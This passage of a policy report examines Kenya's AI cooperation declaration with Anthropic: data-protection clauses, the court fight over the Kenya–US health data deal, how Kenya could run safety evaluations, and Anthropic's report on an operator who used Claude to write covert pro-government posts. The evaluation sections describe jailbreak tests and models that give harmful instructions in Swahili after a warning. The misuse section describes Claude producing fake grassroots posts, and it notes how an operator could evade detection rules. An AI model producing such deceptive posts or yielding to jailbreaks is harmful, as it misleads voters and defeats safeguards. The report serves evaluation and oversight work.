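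A contract can ban training on the data, require its deletion, send disputes to Kenyan courts and oblige Anthropic to tell the ministry about any US demand for the ministry's data, unless a court forbids it. The contract cannot release Anthropic from a US order, and a ministry will rarely know when a supplier has broken a term. Audits help, and the Commissioner has the power to conduct them, but inspecting servers in another country requires the company's cooperation, so the contract would have to grant access. Large cloud suppliers usually offer an outside auditor's certificate instead, which covers their general controls but not how any one patient's note was handled. Maleche and colleagues want the Commissioner to scrutinise and approve data-sharing agreements, but accept that the office would need more resources.

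The safest early projects, such as turning a treatment guideline into plain Swahili, would need no personal data. If a project needs patient notes, removing identifiers and requiring zero data retention would probably reduce the risk more than moving the servers, because there would be less data for anyone to demand or steal.

### The health agreement with the United States

A court case over a much larger deal has already tested how far a Kenyan-law clause protects an agreement. On 4 December 2025 Kenya and the United States signed a five-year health cooperation framework, with $1.6 billion from the US and $850 million in extra Kenyan health spending, along with a data-sharing agreement. Two days earlier the whistleblower Nelson Amenya had posted what appeared to be a model specimen-sharing agreement. He warned that it would open Kenya's entire national health database to the US and that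 US federal law would govern it, according to JURIST's *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* (2026).

The signed data agreement looked more favourable to Kenya. Maleche and colleagues describe terms under which Kenyan law prevails in a disagreement, Kenya keeps sole ownership of the data, and the US may use it only for agreed purposes. Kenya was to share aggregated data and withhold identifiable information "to the maximum extent practical". A US spokesperson also promised that any access would follow Kenyan law, according to allAfrica's *U.S. Says Only Epidemiological Data Will Be Shared Amid Privacy Fears*. allAfrica's *MOH Vows Full Disclosure in Court to Defend Suspended Health Data Deal* (2025) reported that Aden Duale, the Health Cabinet Secretary, maintained that the deal respected Kenya's sovereignty and data-protection laws.

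Maleche and colleagues called the result "data ownership without control". They saw no clear way for Kenya to verify how the US used the data, get it deleted on time or keep it out of other datasets, so compliance depended largely on goodwill. Their argument is sound, although Maleche runs KELIN, a Kenyan health-rights group, and wanted the deal changed. It also applies to the Anthropic clauses, which can preserve Kenya's legal authority over its data without making that authority easy to use.

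The Consumers Federation of Kenya (COFEK) went to court within days. On 11 December the High Court temporarily stopped the transfer of medical data under the deal, according to Capital Business's *High Court Suspends $1.6bn Kenya–US Health Cooperation Framework Over Data Privacy Concerns* (2025). COFEK argued that once the data was abroad, Kenyan courts and regulators could not recall it or oversee its use, as reported in Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026).

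On 19 December Justice E. C. Mwita suspended the whole framework in a separate case filed by Senator Okiya Omtatah. His ruling, published by Kenya Law as *Okoiti v Prime Cabinet Secretary And Cabinet For Foreign and Diaspora Affairs* (2025), records the government lawyer's arguments that the framework was not binding, that the case was premature because nobody had begun to implement it, and that several paragraphs required implementation under Kenyan law. Mwita left the legality of the framework for the full hearing, but found that the petition raised arguable issues and that the court could not reverse a violation of rights once it had happened.

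The Court of Appeal gave more weight to the patients and lifted Mwita's order on 12 May 2026. In its reasons, reported in October, it warned that people who relied on the programme for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment might die if the programme stopped. The government had said the programme served about 1.4 million people. According to allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026), the judges said they had not settled the constitutional dispute.

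High Court Justice Patricia Nyaundi settled the question, at least for now, on 8 December 2026, when she struck down both the framework and the data-sharing agreement. She also refused a 30-day suspension the government had requested for diplomatic and legislative consultations, according to ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026). Both agreements became void immediately because the process behind them had breached the constitutional rules on public participation, transparency and accountability, according to KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya – USA Health Cooperation Framework … Unconstitutional* (2026). The New Statesman, a Ghanaian newspaper, reports in *Court declares Kenya US health funding deal unconstitutional* (2026) that she also rejected the government's defence that the data was mainly aggregated and anonymised, and found that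 a credible threat to rights is enough to bring a case. The government can still appeal, and the Court of Appeal's earlier concern for patients suggests that court might let the programme continue in the meantime.

The Joint Declaration shares some features with the US deal. The first respondent in Omtatah's case was the Prime Cabinet Secretary, who also heads the foreign ministry, and both offices guide the cooperation with Anthropic. No report mentions a public consultation before the New York signing. A challenge to the declaration itself would probably be weaker, because its reported terms commit no data or public money, and Nyaundi treated the US deal as a binding agreement. A follow-on agreement on patient records would presumably be binding, and if a ministry signed one without consulting the public, a court could invalidate it regardless of its terms on Kenyan law.

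KELIN adds that the Data Protection Commissioner's office joined the Attorney General in asking for the 30-day delay. The Commissioner would be the main outside check on a Claude programme that used personal data.

### Selling access to state data

The government is also considering earning money from the data it holds. A draft data governance policy would create a marketplace for anonymised, non-personal national datasets, with implementation due to begin in July 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Kenya wants to monetize its data. But at what cost?* The draft promises benefits for citizens and oversight of data brokers, but leaves the pricing method for later. It calls for consent that people can withdraw, yet treats anonymised data as a national asset that institutions can manage without asking anyone.

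It is unclear which datasets the policy covers. Records from eCitizen, the portal where Kenyans apply and pay for government services, would be an obvious source of revenue. They could also show when a person registered a business, renewed a passport or applied to marry, and a few such dates can identify somebody without a name. The Atlantic Council commentary cites the case of a governor of Massachusetts who was identified in medical data released as anonymous. The researcher Latanya Sweeney found him by matching his birth date, sex and postcode with the voter roll. The Kenyan draft says that non-personal data has no clear definition in Kenyan law, so somebody would have to decide when a record stops being personal.

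AI companies are plausible customers for such a market, especially for text in Swahili and other Kenyan languages, though there is no sign that Anthropic has asked to buy any. A sale would also bypass the protections in the clinic example, because a ban on training in a service contract covers what the clinic sends to Claude and would not stop a company from training on a dataset it had licensed separately. Kenya might not earn much from the sale. The Atlantic Council commentary notes that once a public AI model has been trained on a dataset, later users may find it cheaper to ask the model than to buy the data.

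According to comments by the trade association ACT, the draft would place a new National Data Governance and Emerging Technologies Council over the Data Commissioner's office. ACT asked for a clear division of duties. Without one, the Commissioner could lose influence just as the government gained a financial interest in defining anonymous data loosely.

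## Safety testing and research capacity

Kenya has no company that builds frontier models, and Anthropic doesn't need Kenya's permission to release one. The government can still test AI before officials and citizens rely on it. It could buy access to a model already on sale and check how often the model is wrong, whether it treats some groups worse than others, whether it helps people do harm and how well it works in Swahili. It could also ask to examine a model before release, which would require the developer's help. The reported wording of the Joint Declaration could cover both kinds of testing.

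### Finished models and unreleased ones

Anyone with an API account can test a released model by sending it questions and checking the answers. Testing before release usually concerns dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. The developer has to give testers access to an unreleased model, often with some safeguards switched off, and some tests also require access to the model's internal workings. The results can arrive in time for the developer to change the release.

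African evaluators do not seem to have had access to unreleased models or to the internals of commercial ones. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found none that documented either kind of access.

Pre-release tests would also miss much of what matters to a Kenyan ministry. Tech Policy Press's *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* separates risks from a model's abilities from risks that appear once people use it, such as discrimination and language failures. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in a new setting. For example, it might refuse to explain how to make nerve gas but give a farmer the wrong closing date for a fertiliser subsidy.

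Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, argue that Western test designs can miss severe harms too. Leading developers define a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kenya's economy produces roughly $130 billion a year, so an AI failure could wipe out a year's output without reaching the financial threshold. The researchers propose a threshold of 5% of a country's GDP instead, which for Kenya would be about $6.5 billion. They doubt that Africa has its own forms of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, but they expect African conditions to expose failures that could happen anywhere. Their paper argues for where to look and reports no tests of its own, but it gives Kenya a good reason to write some of the tests.

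### How to run an evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's AI evaluation institute advises testers with few resources to begin with the decision a test will inform and ask which results would change their next step. For example, if the agency that issues national identity cards wants a chatbot to answer questions about lost cards, it should begin with the choice between launching it in English and Swahili, launching it only in English, or dropping it.

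Next, officials collect 400 real questions in each language from service counters and write the correct answers using the current rules. Translating English questions into Swahili would be quicker but worse. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) concluded from a ten-language test that literal translation is insufficient, partly because leftover English names leave questions in mixed languages. Many Kenyans do mix languages, so the agency should include mixed questions in the proportion that people ask them.

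The agency then sets a pass mark, say 85%, before anyone sees the results, because a manager who has already promised a launch will be tempted to accept 82%. It should also measure how often its own clerks are right, since 85% would be an improvement if they are right 75% of the time. Some errors deserve a separate limit. Sending even one person to pay a fee to a fraudster's phone number might be reason enough to stop.

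Two officials grade each answer without seeing each other's grades, and a third settles disagreements. Grading 800 answers twice takes 80 hours at three minutes per answer. A second AI model could grade them in minutes, but the agency would need to check a sample of its grades by hand.

Imagine that the chatbot gets 360 of the 400 English questions right (90%) and 328 of the 400 Swahili ones (82%). The gap is 8 points. Another 400 questions would have given slightly different scores, and the usual formula for the 95% margin of error on a gap between two independent samples gives:

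1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 400 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 400) ≈ 0.048

The margin of error is about 4.8 points, so the true gap is probably between 3 and 13 points, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If the agency had asked the same 400 questions in both languages, the samples would not be independent and it would need a different formula. If the model then answered 320 questions correctly in both languages, 40 only in English and 8 only in Swahili, the gap would still be 8 points but the margin would fall to about 3.3. Neither margin accounts for bad questions, careless grading or changes the supplier makes to the model after the test.

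The English service passes comfortably, because even the low end of its range is about 87%. The Swahili score has a range of about 78% to 86%, so the chatbot might deserve a pass in Swahili, but the agency has no good evidence that it does. Launching only in English would exclude many of the people who most need help. A better choice might be to send Swahili questions to a clerk while programmers look at the 72 wrong answers. If half of them involve one rule that changed last year, giving the chatbot the new rule could fix that half easily. The agency would then need to retest with new questions, because a retest on the old ones would show only that the programmers had fixed those.

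The computing for a test like this costs very little. If each answer uses about 500 tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge), 800 answers use 400,000 tokens. At $10 per million, the minimum price Ireri and colleagues assume for leading models, they would cost $4. Ireri and colleagues worry about larger projects and estimate that one needing 50 million tokens could cost $6,000 a month, but at their minimum price those tokens would cost $500. Staff time is the larger expense. A health tool would also need a trial with patients, because correct answers do not guarantee better care.

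### What tests in African languages have found

Vij and colleagues describe the test most relevant to Kenya, because Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part. Government testers from several countries tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards. Singapore's institute ran the prompts, an AI model graded the answers, and speakers of each language checked the grades. The human verdict counted where the two disagreed.

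Human graders judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, averaged over the languages. Most other languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on the same type of harm, and at least one handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably. Sometimes a model gave a warning in Swahili and then supplied part of the harmful instructions. For a ministry buying a Swahili service, the choice of model may therefore matter more than the general gap between English and other languages. The test used one run per language and few human graders, and neither model was close to today's most capable models.

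A second joint exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The Kenyan chapter of *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes three kinds of simulated user: one with openly malicious aims, one who gives ambiguous or risky instructions in good faith, and one whose innocent request becomes dangerous if the agent is careless. Adan and colleagues report that automated graders disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grading model, and that disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Errors of that size could easily mask the 8-point gap in the identity-card example or produce a false one. In the earlier exercise, Swahili was not among the six languages with disagreement above 5%, so a grader that works on simple answers may fail on an agent's long record of actions.

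The agent test checks only part of Swahili safety. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) praises the Kenyan material but notes that it covers fraud and leaks of sensitive information, but not harmful content or jailbreaks.

A weak model can also look safe because it cannot carry out a harmful request. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a trial of 100 harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, in English, Swahili, Yoruba and three other languages. The researchers discarded the copyright requests because the model would recite English song lyrics but could not write Yoruba well enough to do the same. They still found a safety gap between languages in the other requests. The trial took about two hours on a consumer computer, though it relied on machine translation and used a very small model for grading.

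Evidence on the strongest commercial models is older or less direct. Adan and colleagues describe Uhura, a 2024 project by the African research community Masakhane that translated science and truthfulness questions into six African languages and used them to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Masakhane's AfroBench covers 64 African languages and 15 kinds of task, but it adapts many of its questions from English, so low scores may partly reflect the translation. In a November 2024 pilot by government testers, Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the largest open-weight models, did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba on a general-knowledge exam. In 2025 Anthropic published Claude's scores on a similar translated exam, and it again scored lower in Swahili and Yoruba than in English. Models have improved a great deal since, and exam questions are a poor substitute for questions about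 lost identity cards, so a Kenyan agency would still have to measure its own service.

### Kenya's institute and the international network

Kenya's AI Safety Institute belongs to the international network whose first meeting Thigo attended. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are nine countries and the European Union, and Britain coordinates their work. At a 2026 meeting in Seoul, the members presented testing tools and discussed how to evaluate agents. They also completed their first best-practice guide, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping records. Membership gives Kenya access to testing methods and experienced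 colleagues, but no right to test a company's model.

Adan and colleagues traced what each member did in the network's three published exercises. Kenya graded and analysed Swahili answers in the second. In the third it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought regional risks into an international test, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. According to the paper's main analysis, four institutes outside the leadership contributed substantially to the design of that exercise, and Kenya was the only one of the four with no record of running a model itself.

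Kenya's lack of recorded model runs may have a harmless explanation. Canada has none either, and Adan and colleagues warn that the published reports may leave out work or reflect an agreed division of labour. Software is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Singapore's Moonshot platform and Britain's Inspect toolkit are both free. The Kenyan institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing power. Its team may also be small, as the network's reports credit four Kenyan authors for each of the last two exercises. Two of the four who worked on the multilingual test also co-wrote the paper by Ireri and colleagues, which lists them at private technology organisations. Borrowing specialists is a sensible way to start an institute, but simultaneous requests for tests from several ministries would soon exceed their capacity.

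The African AI safety initiative that Capital FM reported on 17 September 2026 is further from being an institution. The report doesn't mention a mandate, budget or staff. The initiative focuses particularly on protecting children, and Kenya is working on a declaration about safety cooperation with countries including Australia and Britain. Child safety would suit Kenyan testers well, since they could write questions as a 13-year-old in Nairobi would ask them, but the work would need funding.

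Kenya is not a party to a more developed agreement, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, signed it in Paris on 9 November 2026. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of non-sensitive results. Sierra Leone is the only African signatory. The developers commit to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which makes it easy for them to refuse. Kenya could still cite this commitment when it negotiates a follow-on agreement with Anthropic.

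### What other governments have agreed with Anthropic

Singapore signed an MOU with Anthropic in October 2026, about three weeks after the New York signing. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement covers AI safety, security, model evaluation and research on adoption. Anthropic's technical staff are to share knowledge with the Singaporean bodies that test and assure AI, including on how to evaluate models, what standards tests should meet and how to respond when something goes wrong. It also offered to work on skills and to provide data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude.

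Singapore's MOU specifies no funding or staff numbers, so as written it is not much firmer than Kenya's declaration. But Singapore is better placed to use its agreement. Its digital ministry signed the MOU, while Kenya's declaration was signed by the foreign ministry, and Singapore's safety institute led or co-led all three network exercises. More than 1,500 Singapore government engineers use Claude Code, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to cooperate. In June, Singapore also signed an MOU with Microsoft to explore ways of getting access to frontier models for testing, including how safely they work in different languages, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026).

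South Korea's arrangement would be easier for Kenya to copy. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced an MOU with the Korean science ministry under which the company and Korea's AI Safety Institute will evaluate model safety in Korean. Separately, Anthropic promised up to 60 researchers in a university consortium access to Claude for work on subjects including safety and evaluation. A Kenyan version could name the institute in Nairobi, specify Swahili and state how many researchers would get access. The reported terms of the Joint Declaration include none of these details, but a one-page follow-on agreement could add them.

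Access before release is much harder to get. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. The European Union's AI Office has a legal power to request access to frontier models but, according to Constantin, has struggled to get it, including for Anthropic's Mythos. Kenya has no such power and less testing experience than Britain. It would be unwise to build a safety programme on early access that the company can withhold.

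Kenya needs only a small team to test finished models. A programmer, a part-time statistician, two or three Swahili-speaking graders and an official who knows the rules could run the identity-card test. The institute would also need direct access to the models under written terms that last several years. Anthropic's existing programme for outside researchers is a weak substitute, since Adan and colleagues found that it supports one project at a time, requires a new application for each and does not make its publication rules public. The agreement should also stop the company from suspending the accounts of people testing for harmful output, since a tester who sends hundreds of requests about fraud looks much like a fraudster.

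Publication may be the hardest term to negotiate. Constantin cites a Reuters report from October that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought control over what outside reviewers publish. A company has good reason to keep a working jailbreak or an unrepaired security flaw out of a public report, but no comparable reason to suppress a poor Swahili score. Canada's institute favours being as open as possible, except about details that would help attackers or spoil later tests. Kenya could write this into a contract clause giving Anthropic thirty days to point out dangerous details and no veto over the rest.

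### The research strand

It is unclear who would choose the questions for joint research. The July talks favoured African priorities, but funding also affects what researchers study. According to the International Science Council, most funding for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies. Free access to Claude would make it cheap to study, so a university might neglect a small Swahili model that works offline, even if rural clinics needed it more.

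Adan and colleagues describe two studies that gave African researchers very different roles. Hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona. Ten researchers and clinicians from African institutions became co-authors for collecting the images, while the Barcelona team designed the model and did the analysis. The study ran on one ordinary graphics card, so a lack of expensive computers in Africa does not explain this division of work. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used a foundation grant to study speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. It designed the study itself, needed about 20 hours on high-end processors and published its models openly. Sunbird's approach is clearly better for building research capacity, and it was not especially expensive.

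Kenyan researchers already have their own questions to study. A team at the Nairobi firm Qhala criticised HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, for relying on expert opinion over stronger evidence and for neglecting tropical diseases. The team proposed an alternative based on clinical guidelines but did not run it. Funding that alternative would be a more useful start than asking a company for a list of topics. One possible host for such work is Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology (JKUAT), which says its AI centre joined a UN-supported training network in July 2026.

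Short grants are a familiar problem. The British-funded UK–Kenya AI Challenge was a set of joint projects in health care, data management and public services. By March 2025 its partners were already discussing how to continue after the funding cycle, according to the African Centre for Technology Studies' *How Kenya and the UK are Shaping Responsible AI Innovation*. They had also found it difficult to fit diagnostic tools to government protocols and get them officially recognised. A research agreement with Anthropic should, from the beginning, involve the ministry that would adopt the result.

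The agreement should also include a clause on who owns the test questions, grades and finished papers, because Kenyan data law protects personal records but does not cover this. Under Anthropic's commercial terms of 2025, customers owned Claude's answers but could not use them to train a competing model. A Kenyan laboratory that asked Claude to write Swahili training text for its own chatbot might have broken that rule, although making models is a goal of the national strategy. A laboratory planning such work should get written permission first.

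Test questions also lose their value if they leak. A developer that trains a model on them, even by accident, will raise the model's score without making the model more useful. Kenyan researchers could send Anthropic a sample of its model's wrong answers so that the company can fix the underlying problem, and keep several hundred questions private for the next test.

### A company that trains its own examiners

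If Anthropic trains Kenya's evaluators, they will probably learn its tools and its definition of harm. They may also hope it will give them another year of free access, or a job. Adan and colleagues, drawing on the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker, argue that researchers who depend on industry resources can feel pressure to avoid awkward findings even when nobody censors them. In their twelve cases, African teams that designed a test but did not control its computing and model access were at most partly independent. In Uhura, a mild example, OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the authors, but the team published its results independently.

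However, only Anthropic can give testers access to an unreleased Claude model, show them its internal workings or explain why a safeguard failed in Swahili. Kenyan testers who refused all contact with the company would avoid the pressure, but they would learn less about the model and have nobody to fix the problems they found.

The worry is strongest where the company controls both access and publication. It is much weaker for ordinary tests of a finished service, because Kenya can pay for those itself and learn the methods from the network. The government should therefore pay for the account used in tests that decide whether a ministry buys Claude, and testers should put the same questions to at least one rival model and one open-weight model. Company-funded access can be reserved for work that is impossible without it, and whoever publishes the results should state who paid.

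## The use of Claude for covert political posts in Kenya

On 10 September 2026, twelve days before the signing in New York, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people it had caught misusing Claude. One of them was producing Kenyan political posts that looked like the views of ordinary citizens. Anthropic labels this case GTG-54004 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its term for people who abuse AI). The report is the only first-hand account of the case, so the public knows about it mainly through a company that was about to become the Kenyan government's partner.

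### Fifty posts at a time

The operator, a single person according to Anthropic, used Claude over several sessions to produce posts for X in batches of 50. They supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and told Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous comments. Many of the posts praised Opiyo Wandayi, the Energy Cabinet Secretary, for stopping a planned rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the United Opposition coalition was breaking up before the general election due in August 2027. These posts targeted former deputy president Rigathi Gachagua and former president Uhuru Kenyatta. Both men had become increasingly critical of President Ruto's government, according to Techweez's *Claude Used to Push Pro-Government Propaganda in Kenya* (2026).

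Researchers call this "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", the use of fake or covertly directed accounts to make a message look like independent public opinion. The deception is about who is speaking, so even a true post can be deceptive. If Wandayi did stop the price rise, his ministry could praise him for it under its own name, but fifty posts from invented customers would suggest that fifty households had noticed and were grateful.

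Claude mainly helped the operator write more posts and make them sound natural. The operator had already decided on the political message and often brought draft posts for Claude to polish. In several sessions, Claude included a button that copied all the posts at once. A fluent writer could produce 50 short posts in a day, so Claude saved labour but gave the operator no new ability.

The operator used the same template to advertise Kenyan shops under the marketing names "SHANKI" and "Elkins Marketer". For one promotion, Claude rewrote an advertisement as a series of supposedly independent posts, with a link in every fifth one. The operator therefore looks more like a marketer who took political work than a party activist.

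### How Anthropic found the account

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, noticed a repeat offender on its own platform and tipped off Anthropic. Anthropic investigated suspected coordinated activity in Kenya and found the account. It removed the account "and the organization behind it" and wrote new detection rules based on the operator's pattern of behaviour.

Anthropic hasn't published the rules, which is sensible because a description would help people evade them. A rule might flag repeated requests for 50 posts of a fixed length with an instruction to hide that they come from one source. That instruction is probably the most useful signal, because a shop can reasonably ask for 50 draft advertisements, and a candidate can ask for 50 versions of a slogan. But an operator who learned of the rule could ask for 20 posts and leave the instruction out.

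Anthropic needed a tip from its competitor OpenAI to catch this operation, although an AI company can sometimes catch one before a social network does, because it sees the posts while somebody is still writing them. Anthropic credits outside tips for two of the nine influence operations in its report, this one and a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. The OpenAI tip also suggests that the operator knew how to switch AI providers. Somebody banned by both companies could still download an open-weight model and run it privately, so removing the account probably made the work less convenient without ending it.

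It is unclear whom Anthropic told. Its report says in general terms that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but the Kenyan case study does not mention warning X, the police or Kenya's electoral commission.

### Why the case was rated Category One

Anthropic rated the operation with the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The scale has six categories and measures how far a campaign travels:

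- In Category One, the content stays within one community on one platform.
- In Category Two, it reaches either several communities on one platform or one community on several platforms.
- In Category Three, it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- In Category Four, mainstream media pick it up.
- In Category Five, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
- In Category Six, it leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or carries a call for violence.

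Anthropic gave the Kenyan posts its lowest rating, Category One, because it found them on only one platform, among fake accounts and some local participants. If a Nairobi radio station had repeated the claim that the opposition was collapsing, the case would have risen to Category Four. Anthropic gave that rating to the operation in the Central African Republic, which broadcast its material daily on FM radio. No other influence case in the report was rated Category One.

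The evidence Anthropic published doesn't support its claim that the Kenyan activity failed "to reach or influence any real people". Its rating scale tracks where content spreads, so it would miss a voter who read a post, half believed it and told nobody. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't follow an operation directly once the content is posted, and then relies on public research and data from other platforms. Its case study gives no total for the posts, accounts or views. The low rating is still plausible, since fake accounts that mostly repost each other rarely find an audience, but it shows only that Anthropic found no wider spread.

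### Who was responsible

Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement and thought the operation was probably entirely domestic. It doesn't know who was behind it or which organisation was responsible. It judged the network "plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition" based on the posts' pro-administration tone and their hashtags.

The tone of the posts is weak evidence of who paid for them. A minister's aide might commission posts praising him, but so might a party volunteer, a businessman who wanted a favour or a marketer hoping for a contract. The lack of evidence against the government also does little to rule out its involvement. Anthropic could examine the operator's conversations and account details, but a client who hires an agency doesn't need to use Claude. In another case in the same report, Anthropic linked a campaign to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high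 confidence. The operator had given Claude a file naming senior officials as the intended readers of the work. Anthropic describes no comparable document in the Kenyan case.

Anthropic's statement that it removed an organisation it could not identify looks contradictory. One possible explanation is that Anthropic also calls a business customer's account an "organization", and it could close such an account without knowing who controlled it.

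Some press coverage lost these distinctions. *How Opiyo Wandayi Turned Claude AI Into a Political Megaphone* (Bwire, 2026) blamed the minister himself, which nothing in Anthropic's account supports. Kagonye's headline, *How Claude AI was misused to amplify praise for CS Wandayi*, did not identify the culprit. A Capital FM article carried by allAfrica reported the finding on government involvement under a separate subheading. Wandayi, Gachagua and Kenyatta do not seem to have responded publicly. Wandayi's silence proves little, because a politician can benefit from a campaign he neither ordered nor knew about.

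### Paid political posting before this case

Kenya had a market for covert political posts before chatbots could write them. In 2021 the Mozilla Foundation examined campaigns that paid Kenyan influencers to attack civil society groups. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) described accounts that flooded X with similar posts and what appeared to be AI-generated images. More than fifty of the accounts seemed to belong to an initiative by a marketing firm that hired influencers. Anthropic places GTG-54004 in this tradition of agencies paying local influencers to shape opinion.

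An earlier campaign also used Claude. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists Anthropic's March 2025 report on a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake political personas for clients in several countries. Some of its work promoted Kenyan politicians and development projects. The service used Claude to write for the personas and to help decide when each should comment on, like or share a real user's post. The 2026 operator used a much simpler method, which suggests that basic copying persists alongside more elaborate systems.

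Karen Allen discusses the newer case in *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (Institute for Security Studies, October 2026). She notes that fake grassroots campaigns featured in earlier Kenyan elections and argues that AI makes them easier to distribute. She also says the Kenyan operator used Claude to plan the campaign and choose its targets. That overstates Claude's role, since Anthropic found that the operator had decided the core messages beforehand. An AI system that chose which politicians to attack would be a more serious problem than one that rewrote a marketer's drafts.

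Allen mainly recommends that companies and governments share more intelligence. This is sound in general, but it matters who receives the intelligence. If Anthropic finds covert posts that favour the government and warns only a ministry, the ministry may not pass the warning on. The electoral commission would be a better first contact, with X informed at the same time so that it can remove the accounts.

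### What the declaration leaves out

No reported term of the Joint Declaration covers elections, the disclosure of misuse or requests for information about Claude's users. The data clauses concern public data that Kenyan institutions hold, so they wouldn't determine what Anthropic should do with a private operator's chats. The unpublished text might include relevant terms, but detailed rules would fit better in a follow-on agreement.

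Elections could matter even for an ordinary office contract. Suppose the energy ministry bought thirty Claude accounts and a press officer asked for 50 posts about lower electricity bills. Publishing them under the ministry's name would be normal government communication. But if the officer passed them to influencers who posed as electricity customers, that would be the same conduct as in GTG-54004 and would break Anthropic's ban on coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Anthropic would then have to investigate a paying customer inside a partner government. It would also have fewer records to examine if it had promised that customer zero retention, which makes sense for a clinic's patient notes. A press office should therefore have different retention terms from a clinic.

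Requests for user data are harder because a government can have good or bad reasons for making them. Kenyan police might want to know who paid for fake posts before an election, or who drafted a leaflet accusing a minister of corruption. A Kenyan court order does not automatically bind a company in California, so the police would probably need help from the US authorities. That route is slow, but it gives somebody outside Kenya a chance to object. A follow-on agreement shouldn't give ministries a quicker private channel, but Anthropic could publish how many requests it receives from Kenya and how many it grants.

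Malaysia's experience shows how little a government may learn after a public report. Anthropic reported that a Turkish technology company had used Claude to run about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters. The company had also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, though Anthropic found no evidence that it got one. The day after the report, the MCMC denied any involvement, according to Utusan Malaysia's *MCMC nafi manipulasi sentimen politik* (2026). By mid-November it was asking Anthropic for more information, according to The Star's *MCMC seeks details from Anthropic over alleged AI use in political manipulation* (2026). Morden's *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (2026) reports that a deputy minister told parliament on 23 November that the investigation had made no further progress because Anthropic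 had not replied.

That is the Malaysian government's account, and Anthropic may have had legal reasons for the delay. It may also have been cautious about giving user data to a body mentioned in its own report. But a Kenyan investigator should expect similar difficulty, and ten weeks would be a long time to wait during an election campaign.

### Whether Anthropic would report on a partner

The threat report covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that includes Thigo's July talks with the company's leadership. Anthropic could have been investigating the Kenyan account while its chief executive was discussing a partnership, though it hasn't published the date of OpenAI's tip. It then signed a declaration on responsible AI with a government whose political allies appeared to benefit from the posts. The officials' reported remarks at the signing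 don't mention the case.

The same dates also support a more favourable view of Anthropic. It could have left out a small case from Kenya or waited until after the ceremony, but it published the case, named a serving cabinet secretary as the subject of the praise and described the operator as pro-government. The rest of the report was also blunt. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) covered the report's findings on state surveillance, which included Chinese and Iranian operations. Anthropic also described a consultant to Mali's security authorities who used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications across the country's mobile networks.

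The favourable view seems better supported for September 2026, but this case was a fairly easy test of whether Anthropic would publish. The campaign was small, Anthropic had found no government link, and it had no known contracts with Kenyan ministries to lose. OpenAI also knew about the operator and could have published its own account, so silence would have carried some risk. Anthropic would find it much harder to report that a Kenyan security agency had built something like the Malian system, particularly if the health and education ministries were paying customers by then.

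Outsiders would struggle to notice if Anthropic gave way to that pressure. The company chooses which cases to publish and describes them as its "most notable and novel" ones, a standard that would justify leaving out almost any small operation. Competitors can reveal some omissions, and so can journalists and researchers who study the posts, but none of them can see what happens in a Claude account.

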